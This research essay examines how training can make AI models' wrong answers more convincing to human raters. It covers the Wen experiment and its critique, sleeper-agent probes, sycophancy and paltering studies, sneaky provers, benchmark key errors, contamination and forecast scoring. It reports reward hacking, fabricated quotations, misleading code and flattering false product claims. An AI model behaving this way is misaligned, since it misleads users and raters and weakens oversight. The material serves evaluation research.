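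The cause of the other two changes is less certain. The reward did not directly favour tangled code, and critics of the experiment have proposed an explanation that has more to do with the software than with human judgment.

### A control trained on true correctness

If the imperfect reward caused the effect, a perfect reward should remove most of it. Wen and colleagues tested this by repeating the training with correctness as the reward. The reading model received a reward only when it chose the right answer, and the programming model only when its program passed every test. People then rated the results on 160 of the original 250 questions.

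Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False approval increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. This is evidence that the extra false approvals depend on the choice of reward and are not a side effect of reinforcement learning in general. The rise in correctness also suggests that the training code could improve a model with a suitable reward.

The low false approval rate in reading is partly due to the model's arguments being weak in general. The model received no reward for its arguments, so most were unconvincing, and raters often answered "unsure", which counted as a rejection. This also lowered approval of correct answers. The programming result was clearer. Raters became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

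The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it using a method that had worked almost perfectly on "sleeper agents", which are models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance. One possible reason is that a model sabotaging code on a trigger carries some internal trace of doing so, whereas a model that can't solve the problem has no comparable trace. The result does not settle this, but it suggests that tools built to catch deliberate deception may not catch errors that merely look right.

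### The case against the experiment

Chandna and colleagues originally meant to build on this work. They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and saw the same pattern in training: reward rose while accuracy drifted down. But they then found that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

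This led them to the code, where they found two problems with the reading task.

The model in training saw only the beginning of each story. The code cut the text to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. Llama 2 can accept only 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was unavoidable, but that limit is about 8.5 times the length used. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for about 86–88% of the examples.

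The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. It therefore could not check whether a quotation was real or an answer was right, and could reward an argument only for sounding plausible.

Together, these choices leave a model with little to learn except persuasion. It usually can't find the right answer, and it would earn no reliable reward for finding it. A model that nearly always answers "B" is in effect arguing for a randomly assigned answer, and training improves the argument. Fabricated quotations are to be expected under these conditions, because no judge in the training could check them.

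Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up and trained again. They made three changes:

1. Both the model and the reward model received the full story.
2. Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts much longer texts, replaced Llama-2-7B.
3. The model gave its reasoning before its answer, and the reward model received clearer instructions on how to judge.

Accuracy now rose along with the reward, from about 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

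The critics had changed three things at once, so to find out which one mattered, they ran a further test that restored the shortened stories but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, which is good evidence that access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the new model or the new prompts must be at least partly responsible for its disappearance. This is hard to reconcile with the critics' summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing text. They did not test the effects of the new model and the new prompts separately.

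Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward, as a reward that rises while accuracy falls. Using that pattern as the test has another problem, because raters can be misled more often even when accuracy stays flat, if the arguments for wrong answers improve. A run in which accuracy stays near chance may therefore still have made the model's mistakes more convincing, and only human verdicts on the answers would show whether it had.

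The programming experiment had milder faults. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit, so the model did not see the end of them. Its own programs also had to fit into 384 tokens. That limit favors dense code, which could explain why the programs became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if it accounted for most of the programming effect.

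They also repaired only one of the three set-ups, largely because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They argue that the task-specific reward model must have the same fault, since it wasn't given the story either, but they didn't retrain with it. They didn't repeat the human study with the repaired model. That model was right more often, but its remaining mistakes could have been more or less convincing than before.

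### The reply, and what is still in dispute

When the critique first appeared, in December 2025, it included a reply from the original researchers. They said the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because real raters can't check a long article for every answer and withholding the passage from the reward model imitated that. They added that earlier research on supervising AI systems had also used judges who lacked the text, and that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. The leading laboratories can afford to train on long texts, they said, but many other companies can't. Their main argument was that the effect was unintended, in the sense that they had never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception as such.

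The critics answered some of these points. Chandna and colleagues noted that the paper never mentions the shortened stories or the reward model's missing passage, so they suspected that these were bugs rather than design choices. The judges in the earlier research also had help that this reward model lacked, such as a tool that showed whether each quotation was genuine and, in some versions, an opposing debater.

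The reply seems right about the word "unintended". A developer can build a reward that favours plausible nonsense without meaning to, and most known cases of reward hacking began that way. The reply is weaker on "ordinary". The human raters in this experiment had the passage for three minutes, while the reward model never had it. A reward meant to imitate hurried people should be able to check answers against the passage at least a little, but this one couldn't. The paper had also presented its method as standard practice, with no indication that the model was answering questions about stories it had mostly not been given.

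The human measurements are not in dispute. The raters, who had a time limit and were paid to be accurate, approved wrong answers from the trained models much more often than wrong answers from the starting models. Whatever the reason for the models' behaviour, this shows that a change in training can raise false approval by about 20 points while correctness stays the same, and that a study of this size can detect an increase that large.

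We don't yet know how often training makes commercial models' wrong answers more convincing, or by how much. The reading results provide little evidence on this, because the faults all tend to enlarge the effect. The programming results are better evidence, since most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward did measure part of correctness. But they come from ten raters, one small model and a reward that nobody with the full test suite would use today.

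### Feedback from people who cannot check

Both sides' results fit the mechanism described earlier, in which training raises correctness only if whoever supplies the reward can tell right answers from wrong ones. In practice, the effect of training would then depend on how often real feedback comes from people who can't check the answers.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a situation in which people can't check a model's claims. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. In the main test, a model advises a shopper who wants a certain feature but can see only the prices of three products. The model has a table of the products' features, and the researchers vary whether the cheapest product has the feature, lacks it or has no entry for it in the table.

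The experiment compared Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning for the user's immediate satisfaction. The figures below give the share of cases in which the model stated that the product had the feature.

| What the model's table said | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

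The calculation that separates a rater's discrimination from their bias also works for the model's own claims. The d′ for distinguishing products that have the feature from products that lack it falls from about 2.3 to 1.5, and the bias moves by about 1.3 towards "yes". The model's claims were therefore less informative, but the larger change was a general shift towards the pleasing answer.

Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave to each option to estimate what it "believed". After training, its claims followed these estimates less closely, and an index of the gap rose by 0.285. The index is one minus the strength of the correlation between the estimates and the claims, so it is near zero when the claims follow the estimates closely and one when the two are unrelated. The researchers take the rise to mean that the model had become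 less committed to reporting what its table contained, not that it had become confused about the products. In the reading experiment, by contrast, the trained model often had no access to the right answer.

The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score rose to more than 80%, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. This share is not an approval rate, because being satisfied with advice is different from judging it correct. It is also safer not to count the scores as human ratings, because the paper calls the scorers only "evaluators" where it reports the result.

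The evidence on misleading style is weaker. A language model, o3-mini, labelled the responses for habits such as "paltering", which means saying true things in order to mislead. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping test, but by only about 8% and 4% on two broader sets of prompts. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 people, o3-mini's labels matched the human majority 70–90% of the time, but the people barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). More concretely, the estimated loss from a purchase that followed paltering almost doubled after training, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed about the same. A true but selective statement is presumably harder to doubt than a bare assertion.

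In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on factual and medical questions. They also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. No raters judged whether the answers were correct, so the study can't show that people found the warmer models' mistakes more convincing. Its relevance to the gap between approval and correctness is indirect. A developer who makes a model friendlier might see approval hold steady and miss a decline in correctness.

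### When the reward is correctness

The control experiment above suggests that rewarding only correct answers might avoid the problem entirely, but two other studies complicate that conclusion.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model only to reach the right answer on grade-school mathematics problems can make its solutions less "legible", meaning harder for a reader to check. This does not necessarily raise approval, since it may simply make raters worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

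The proposed remedy is a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, plays two roles. In the "helpful" role it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats. The idea is that a solution clear enough for a weaker model to check should be clear enough for a person.

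The researchers then asked people to judge the solutions in limited time. Over the course of training, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The sneaky prover was trained to fool a small model, but what it learned also worked on people. Wen and colleagues' hypothesis depends on the same kind of transfer, because their models were also trained without human raters. However, the sneaky prover was deliberately rewarded for deception, so this result doesn't show whether models trained without such a reward would also learn to mislead people.

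Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied hallucinations in models that describe images and answer questions about them. A hallucination here is a statement that the image contradicts. Some are obvious, such as calling a cloudy sky clear. Others are what the researchers call elusive, such as describing a boat as wooden when its material is hard to make out.

To sort the hallucinations into obvious and elusive ones, the researchers had 65 volunteers check statements against images, with five people per item and a limit of 20 seconds. A hallucination counted as obvious if at least four of the five judged it correctly. It counted as elusive if at most two did, or if three did and the typical response took more than 12 seconds. The resulting dataset has 1,114 obvious items, 715 elusive ones and 899 with no hallucination.

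They then trained three models with a reinforcement-learning method called DAPO, which rewarded only correct answers. They also trained a variant, DAPO-V, that punishes some mistakes more than others. Its reward for an answer is

R = C − k(1 − a)(1 − C)

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a is the share of volunteers who judged that item correctly, and k sets the size of the penalty. A wrong answer on an item that everybody got right costs nothing extra. If only one volunteer in five got it right, the extra cost is 0.8k. During training, k rises whenever the weighted error rate exceeds a fixed budget and falls when it drops below.

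The researchers also ran a human evaluation of one of the three models, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. Each version of the model described the same images, and the researchers picked out descriptions that contained errors. Ten participants then judged 100 of these faulty descriptions per version, without knowing which version had written them.

| Version | Accuracy on elusive questions | Errors that people detected | Average time per judgment |
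|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.7% | 70.0% | 12.4 s |
| Correctness only (DAPO) | 56.8% | 60.0% | 13.2 s |
| With the extra penalty (DAPO-V) | 65.1% | 77.2% | 11.8 s |

Training on correctness improved the model, including on questions that people find hard to check, but people then caught fewer of the remaining mistakes. False approval on faulty descriptions rose from 30% to 40%. The reward included no human preference or approval, so a rising false approval rate does not prove that a developer trained the model to please people.

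The most likely explanation is that training removed the easy mistakes first. Unlike Wen and colleagues' comparison, this test showed people a different set of errors for each version of the model. Accuracy on obvious items rose from 53.4% to 80.6%. If the test questions had the same proportions as the full dataset, elusive items made up about 48% of the model's errors on the two types combined before training and 59% after. That shift would lower the detection rate even if the model's descriptions had not become more convincing.

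This doesn't explain everything, because by the same calculation elusive items account for about 55% of the DAPO-V version's errors, still more than before training, yet people caught its errors most often. The accuracy figures come from test questions and the detection figures from free descriptions, so the two need not match. The extra penalty depends on the question, not on the wording of the answer. It gave the variant a stronger incentive to get hard-to-check items right, but no incentive to make its mistakes easier to spot. If its errors really are more visible, that is a by-product.

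The study is small. If each of the ten participants judged all 100 descriptions, there were 1,000 verdicts per version, and the 10-point fall in detection would have a margin of error of about ±4 points if those verdicts were independent. But verdicts on the same description are not independent. In the worst case, where all ten verdicts on a description count as one, the margin is about ±13 points and the fall could be chance. The 17-point difference between the two trained versions would still exceed the margin, though this does not account for differences among the ten participants. The detection rates also cover only faulty descriptions, so people may have been more likely to reject anything the variant wrote.

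## Building verified answer sets that stay informative

A false approval rate is only as reliable as the check that sorts right answers from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues took their reading and programming questions from existing verified answer sets, which pair questions with an answer key or another independent check. A developer who wants to follow several releases has a harder job, because the key must be accurate, the questions must stay out of the models' training data, and the models must keep getting some of them wrong.

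### Writing the questions and settling the key

The usual order of work is:

1. The builders choose a domain in which something other than a rater's impression can settle whether an answer is right. Running a program does this, and so does waiting for the outcome of a future event.
2. Experts write questions, each with an answer and a justification.
3. Other experts answer the questions without seeing the key.
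4. Where they disagree with the key, the writer and the other experts go through the reasoning together, then correct the key, rewrite the question or drop it.
5. The builders keep some or all of the questions private.
6. Someone outside the project audits the set, ideally before the first measurement wave and again once there are model answers to examine.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows what the expert checks involve. According to Inspect Evals' *GPQA* documentation, domain experts wrote the 448 questions, and people at PhD level in the relevant field get 65% of them right. Most developers report scores on a subset called Diamond. According to Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, Diamond consists of the 198 questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts got right.

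The experts' agreement is good evidence for the answer key, because people working separately are unlikely to settle on the same wrong option unless they share a misconception. The non-experts' failure is weaker evidence that a question is hard, because three people guessing at random among four options would meet the condition 84% of the time. The rule also makes non-experts look worse than they are. Guessers are right 25% of the time, but their recorded accuracy on the questions that pass this filter would be about 17%, because the filter removes questions that most of them guessed correctly. Measuring how well non-experts do on Diamond therefore requires answers from new people.

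A vote cannot replace the discussion in step 4. If three experts are each right 65% of the time, independently, a majority is right only 72% of the time. Dropping every disputed question is quicker and gives a cleaner answer key, but it leaves only the questions on which experts agree easily. Raters may catch mistakes on those questions more easily than mistakes in the field as a whole.

Keeping questions private protects against models that have memorized the answers. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, maintains it with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI at the time had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest level, with their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. In the easier tiers,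 OpenAI had all 290 problems but only 237 solutions.

Comparing a model's scores on the two parts is a simple test for leakage. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55%. Epoch considers neither difference statistically significant, and with 20 problems in one part, the test would detect only a very large leak.

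Private questions can also leak through raters, who have to see them. A rater who pastes a question into a chatbot, as some of Wen and colleagues' recruits seemed to do, gives it to the chatbot's developer.

### How each kind of check fails

| Check | It marks right answers wrong when... | It marks wrong answers right when... |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice key | the key names the wrong option, or two options are defensible | the model guesses, or reaches the right option by bad reasoning |
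| Hidden unit tests | the tests demand details that the task never mentioned | no test covers the case in which the program fails |
| Proof checker | the formal statement asks for more than the original problem, or the model cannot put a sound proof into formal language | the formal statement is easier than the original problem |
| Expert panel | the experts share a misconception | the experts miss the same subtle mistake as the raters |

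*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers, most of them used as training rewards. Checkers that compare a written answer with a key mostly err by being too strict. In mathematics, they almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected an average of 7–14% of right ones. On general science questions, they rejected an average of 42–65% of right answers. Many of these rejections came from differences in notation, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2".

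Unit tests more often pass wrong code than reject correct code. HumanEval is a popular set of small programming problems. When researchers expanded its tests about 80-fold, measured success fell by up to 19–29%. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software projects, an attacker who could try repeatedly found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure does not measure how often an ordinary model's mistakes pass the tests.

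More tests help, but they also introduce errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) uses MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, for which another project had generated roughly 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained a small model using the original tests as the reward and collected the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. An audit using written rules, with people settling disputed cases, confirmed that 48% of these programs were wrong (95% interval 36–61%). For two other models, the shares were 45% and 63%. A developer who treated the larger suite as correct would therefore have counted many acceptable programs as mistakes.

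A wrong program that passes a weak set of tests will pass it every time, so sampling the model more often does not average out the error. A builder can look for weak tasks in advance, as Zhang did, by sampling 16 programs per task from a model and noting which tasks have programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. The tasks that looked weak in this audit were mostly the ones where suspect programs later earned rewards during training (a rank correlation of 0.80).

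Of the four, proof checkers are the most reliable at their task, confirming that each step of a proof follows from the last. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof that passes establishes the formal statement. But people, or increasingly AI models, still have to translate the original problem into that statement, and they can get it wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, including statements that were trivially true and statements that nobody could prove. The auditors had mechanical proof of only 398 of these faults.

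The translation also takes a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI-generated solution to a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The ordinary proof took 18 pages, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result missing from the Lean library. A model that finds a sound argument but cannot formalize it therefore scores zero.

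Where none of these is available, a developer could use another language model as the check, but that model may fail in the same way as the raters. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without access to reference answers approved 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's. If a developer had used that judge to score correctness, most of the stronger model's mistakes would have counted as right answers, and the gap between rater approval and correctness would have looked small.

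### Errors in well-known answer sets

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but many still contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these errors were real. After human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed seven.

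The faults in SWE-bench Verified were mostly in the tests. OpenAI stopped using the set in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the set was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its material in training. According to *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), from the news service Whale Alert, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly failed and judged 59.4% of them flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required particular function names that the task description never gave, and in 18.8% they checked for unrelated features. Models from three companies could also reproduce the exact published repair for some tasks.

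OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. An independent audit of the whole set, which a LessWrong user described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24%. The two audits probably used different criteria for a broken task, but even the lowest figure would make a measurement of false approval unreliable, as the next calculation shows. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

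Older and easier sets have the same problem. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined samples from 15 well-known sets to produce "platinum" versions, in which a perfect score is attainable. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. Excluding the one image-based set, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise defective, and corrected the answers to 26 more. A builder who rechecked only the answer key would therefore have missed most of the defects. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 27 of 300 questions (9%) were faulty by the paper's counts, although its introduction gives 5%.

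In most of the 15 sets, these faults accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. This share matters in a study of raters because the study measures false approval on those apparent failures.

Both OpenAI's first audit and the platinum study started from answers that the check had marked wrong. This is an efficient way to find right answers that a bad key rejects, but it can't find wrong answers that the key accepts. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are therefore lower bounds, since every model may read an ambiguous question the same way the key does. A builder should also audit a random sample of answers that passed.

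Benchmarks need all of this even when people review them carefully at the start. Each task in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, received an average of three hours of human review, and an AI agent searched for ways to cheat. Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, then asked a Claude model to rate how well each task's tests covered its instructions. The model rated 15 tasks middling or poor, and in Gabor's judgment the tasks with these ratings had real faults. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built a more systematic tool of this kind because, they argue, human annotators cannot reliably catch hidden assumptions in complex tasks.

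### What a bad key does to the false approval rate

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and makes 40 real mistakes. The answer key has errors, so it marks 30 right answers as wrong. Raters approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

The study now has 70 answers marked wrong. Raters approve 16 of the 40 real mistakes and 27 of the 30 good answers, so the measured false approval rate is 43/70, or 61%. The true rate is 40%. In general, if h is the share of "wrong" answers that are really right,

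measured f = (1 − h)f + h(1 − m)

Here h is 3/7. The bad key counts some of the raters' correct approvals as mistakes. It also lowers their measured d′, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, from 1.53 to 0.99.

The distortion grows as models improve, because real mistakes disappear and the errors in the key do not. If the key keeps rejecting 30 right answers and the raters never change, the measurements would be:

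| Real mistakes in 1,000 answers | True false approval | Measured false approval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40% | 45% |
| 100 | 40% | 52% |
| 40 | 40% | 61% |
| 10 | 40% | 78% |

Although the models' mistakes have not changed, a developer would see false approval rise steadily across four releases and might well conclude that training was making the mistakes more convincing.

Errors in the answer key affect the gap itself less. Approval is 88% regardless of the key, but correctness measured against the key is 93% when it is really 96%, so the gap appears to be −5 points when it is −8. The measured gap is too high by the share of all answers that are right but marked wrong, minus the share that are wrong but marked right. If this error were constant, the change in the gap between releases would be correct.

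False passes, by contrast, lower the measured false approval rate. Suppose a model writes 100 wrong programs and 20 of them pass a weak test suite. Those 20 probably contain subtle faults, so say raters approve 70% of them and 40% of the other 80. The true false approval rate is 46%, but the study counts only the 80 as wrong and reports 40%. The most convincing mistakes are then the most likely to be left out. When a careful rater rejects one of the 20, the study counts that as a false rejection.

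Repairing the first kind of error takes little work for a good model, since experts need to recheck only the 70 answers marked wrong. They should do so without knowing what the raters decided. If they rechecked only the 43 of these that raters had approved, they would find 27 of the 30 good answers and leave the other three in the data as mistakes that raters had caught. Measured false approval would then be 37%, slightly too low. Rechecking new releases more thoroughly than old ones would do more damage, because measured false approval would fall for reasons unrelated to the models.

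### When the models stop making mistakes

Evaluators call a set saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the set no longer distinguishes between them. For a study of raters, a set becomes less informative earlier, as soon as wrong answers become scarce.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 went from hard to saturated within a few releases. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original version, giving 30 wrong answers to 48 private problems, though errors in the answer key may explain some of them. The corrected version has 43 problems, two of them public, so scores are normally based on the other 41. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra got 40 of those right and one wrong, a score of 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Having more raters judge that one wrong answer would show only how convincing that particular mistake is. At the same error rate, it would take more than 14,000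 such problems to collect the 350 wrong answers called for by the earlier sample-size calculation.

Switching to the hardest available questions may not help. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 problems that no one had solved by August 2026, and a model must submit a Lean proof or disproof for each. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two and four other models solved none. Every unsuccessful attempt ran out of budget without a verified proof, so none produced a finished answer that a rater could mistake for a correct one. Epoch AI reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by 29 October, so this set is also shrinking as a test of new results.

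Questions can also be too hard for the raters. If no rater can check an answer in the time allowed, false approval reflects raters' general willingness to approve answers. The most useful questions are those that the model gets wrong fairly often and that raters have some chance of checking.

One shortcut is to keep only the questions that the newest model fails. This guarantees wrong answers but biases the comparison against that model. It failed some of those questions by chance and would get them right on a second attempt, while the questions were not selected for older models' chance failures. Builders can avoid this bias by using models outside the series to choose the questions.

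### Replacing questions without breaking the series

Builders of a long-running set must therefore keep adding questions, but each addition can make results harder to compare with earlier waves. If false approval falls after the questions change, the reason may be that the new model's mistakes are easier to spot, or that mistakes on the new questions are easier to spot regardless of the model.

Correcting an existing question is the simplest case. If the fault is only in the key or the scoring program, stored answers can be rescored. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch could rescore the models' existing answers. A rater study can do the same with stored verdicts. If the wording of the question has changed, however, the models must answer it again and the raters must judge the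 new answers.

Adding new questions requires an overlap. The builders keep a common core that appears in every wave, and when new questions arrive, at least one release answers both the old and the new ones, with the same raters judging both. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, turns this overlap into a single scale. Its basic model gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly as

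P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so difficulties from two separate tests are not comparable until some shared questions or shared test-takers tie them together. If the core questions come out 0.8 higher on average in one analysis than in the other, one subtracts 0.8 from everything in the higher one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* serves a similar purpose on a larger scale, combining many benchmarks into one number for comparing models over time.

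The same idea works for false approval. Let v describe how readily raters approve a release's mistakes, and u how easily mistakes on a particular question get past them. Then

P(approval of a wrong answer) = σ(v + u)

Suppose raters approve 40% of a release's wrong answers on the old questions and 30% on the new ones. The release and raters are the same, so the difference comes from the questions. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the two rates are −0.41 and −0.85, a difference of 0.44. The next release answers only the new questions, and raters approve 38% of its wrong answers. Adding 0.44 to the log-odds of 38% gives the equivalent of 49% on the old questions. False approval has therefore risen from 40% to 49% on a comparable basis, although the raw figures fell from 40% to 38%.

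This calculation assumes that the new questions shift every release by the same amount, and it adds noise. If the overlap contains 100 wrong answers from each set of questions, and all the judgments are independent, the shift of 0.44 has a margin of error of about 0.59. The adjusted 49% could be anywhere from 35% to 63%, before allowing for error in the new wave. Replacing the whole set at once can therefore hide the change the series is meant to detect. If only a small part is replaced each time, most of the comparison still uses identical questions. The mixed-effects model described earlier can make the adjustment alongside its other estimates, because it already includes an effect for each question.

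The core questions also become less useful as models improve. Once new models answer them correctly, builders can still use them to link correctness scores, but have no wrong answers for linking false approval. Builders need core questions that neighbouring releases both get wrong reasonably often. They should also watch for a core question that suddenly becomes much easier than the others, since its answer may have leaked. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch plans to filter out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest, which is fair but leaves fewer problems each time.

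### Good work that a pass or fail does not capture

The maintainers of a software project may reject a program that passes every test because it duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions or is so hard to read that nobody wants to maintain it. Gupta and Joshi make a similar point about mathematics, where a correct final answer that rests on flawed steps is a false pass if the aim is valid reasoning.

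The choice of standard can reverse the sign of the gap. If 80 out of 100 programs pass the tests, maintainers would accept 50, and raters approve 70, then the raters are 10 points too strict by the tests and 20 points too lenient by the maintainers' standard. If raters can only mark a program as "good" or not, nobody can tell which standard they had in mind, and a rater who rejects ugly but working code is recorded as having made a mistake.

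The remedy is to ask raters two questions: whether the program does what the task requires, and whether they would accept it into the project. The tests can check their answers to the first question, but answers to the second can only be compared with the maintainers' own judgment, which varies from person to person. Including unlabelled human-written changes that the project accepted helps, because maintainers will probably reject some of those too, and that rejection rate gives a baseline for the AI's work.

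## Using questions that resolve after a model is released

If an answer set exists before a model is trained, the model may have learned the answers, and careful editing of the set can't fix this. Such contamination raises verified correctness without making the model better at new questions, and it also distorts the gap between approval and correctness.

Suppose a model would get 60% of unfamiliar questions right, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Approval is then 70%, so the gap between approval and correctness is 10 points. Now suppose the model has memorized the answers to a quarter of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Correctness rises to 70% and approval to 75%, so the gap falls to 5 points, even though raters still approve 40% of wrong answers. Later releases train on newer text, which is more likely to contain the published answers to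 a test. Contamination alone could make the gap appear to narrow from release to release.

No model can memorize the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet, so questions about the future avoid the problem.

### Collecting verdicts before the outcome

A measurement wave with such questions has five steps:

1. The developer freezes the model, along with its search tools and its system prompt (the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation).
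2. The developer collects questions that have a closing date and an exact rule for deciding the outcome.
3. Every release in the comparison answers the same questions on the same day and explains its answers. The developer stores them with a timestamp.
4. Raters judge the answers while nobody knows the outcomes.
5. After the closing date, the developer scores both the answers and the raters' verdicts.

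A company can update the system prompt without changing the model, so the prompt can include facts from after the model's training data ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions a version of Anthropic's Claude whose training data ended in November 2024 but whose system prompt reportedly named the president inaugurated in January 2025.

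Researchers must put the questions to every release on the same day, because a later answer can draw on more news. They therefore have to run older releases again for each wave of questions, which is possible only while the company still offers them.

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench also add new questions regularly, but those questions already have answers. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects recent problems from programming contests. A model whose training ended before a contest can't have memorized its problems, but a later model might have, and any model or rater with web access could look up a solution. These sets give results immediately, though, and their answers are plainly right or wrong, unlike many forecasts.

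### Scoring forecasts and defining approval

Forecasters usually answer with a probability. The standard measure of accuracy for a yes/no question is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

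A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one model forecasts 70% while another forecasts 30%. If the event happens, the first model's squared error is 0.09 and the second's is 0.49. If it doesn't, the errors swap, so the worse forecast scores better 30% of the time. Over 20 independent questions like this one, the worse forecaster has the lower total error about 2% of the time.

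Luck can also create a gap between approval and correctness when the model has misled nobody. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 questions that each have a 70% chance of resolving "yes". A perfect rater would approve all 100 answers, since each is more likely right than wrong. About 70 would turn out right, so approval would exceed correctness by about 30 percentage points.

Asking raters for a probability after they read the model's forecast and explanation avoids this problem. The perfect rater would say 70% each time, which matches the outcomes. If raters give the events in a set of confident forecasts an average probability of 85%, but only 60% happen, they were too trusting by 25 percentage points.

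To take the model's own probability into account, the developer can compare the Brier score that a rater implicitly expects with the score that the forecast earns. A rater who thinks an event has probability q implicitly expects a forecast of p to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

If the model assigns an event a 90% probability and raters estimate 85%, the expected score is 0.13. If such events happen only 60% of the time, the actual average score is 0.33. The difference of 0.20 corresponds to the approval–correctness gap because it measures how much worse the forecasts were than raters believed.

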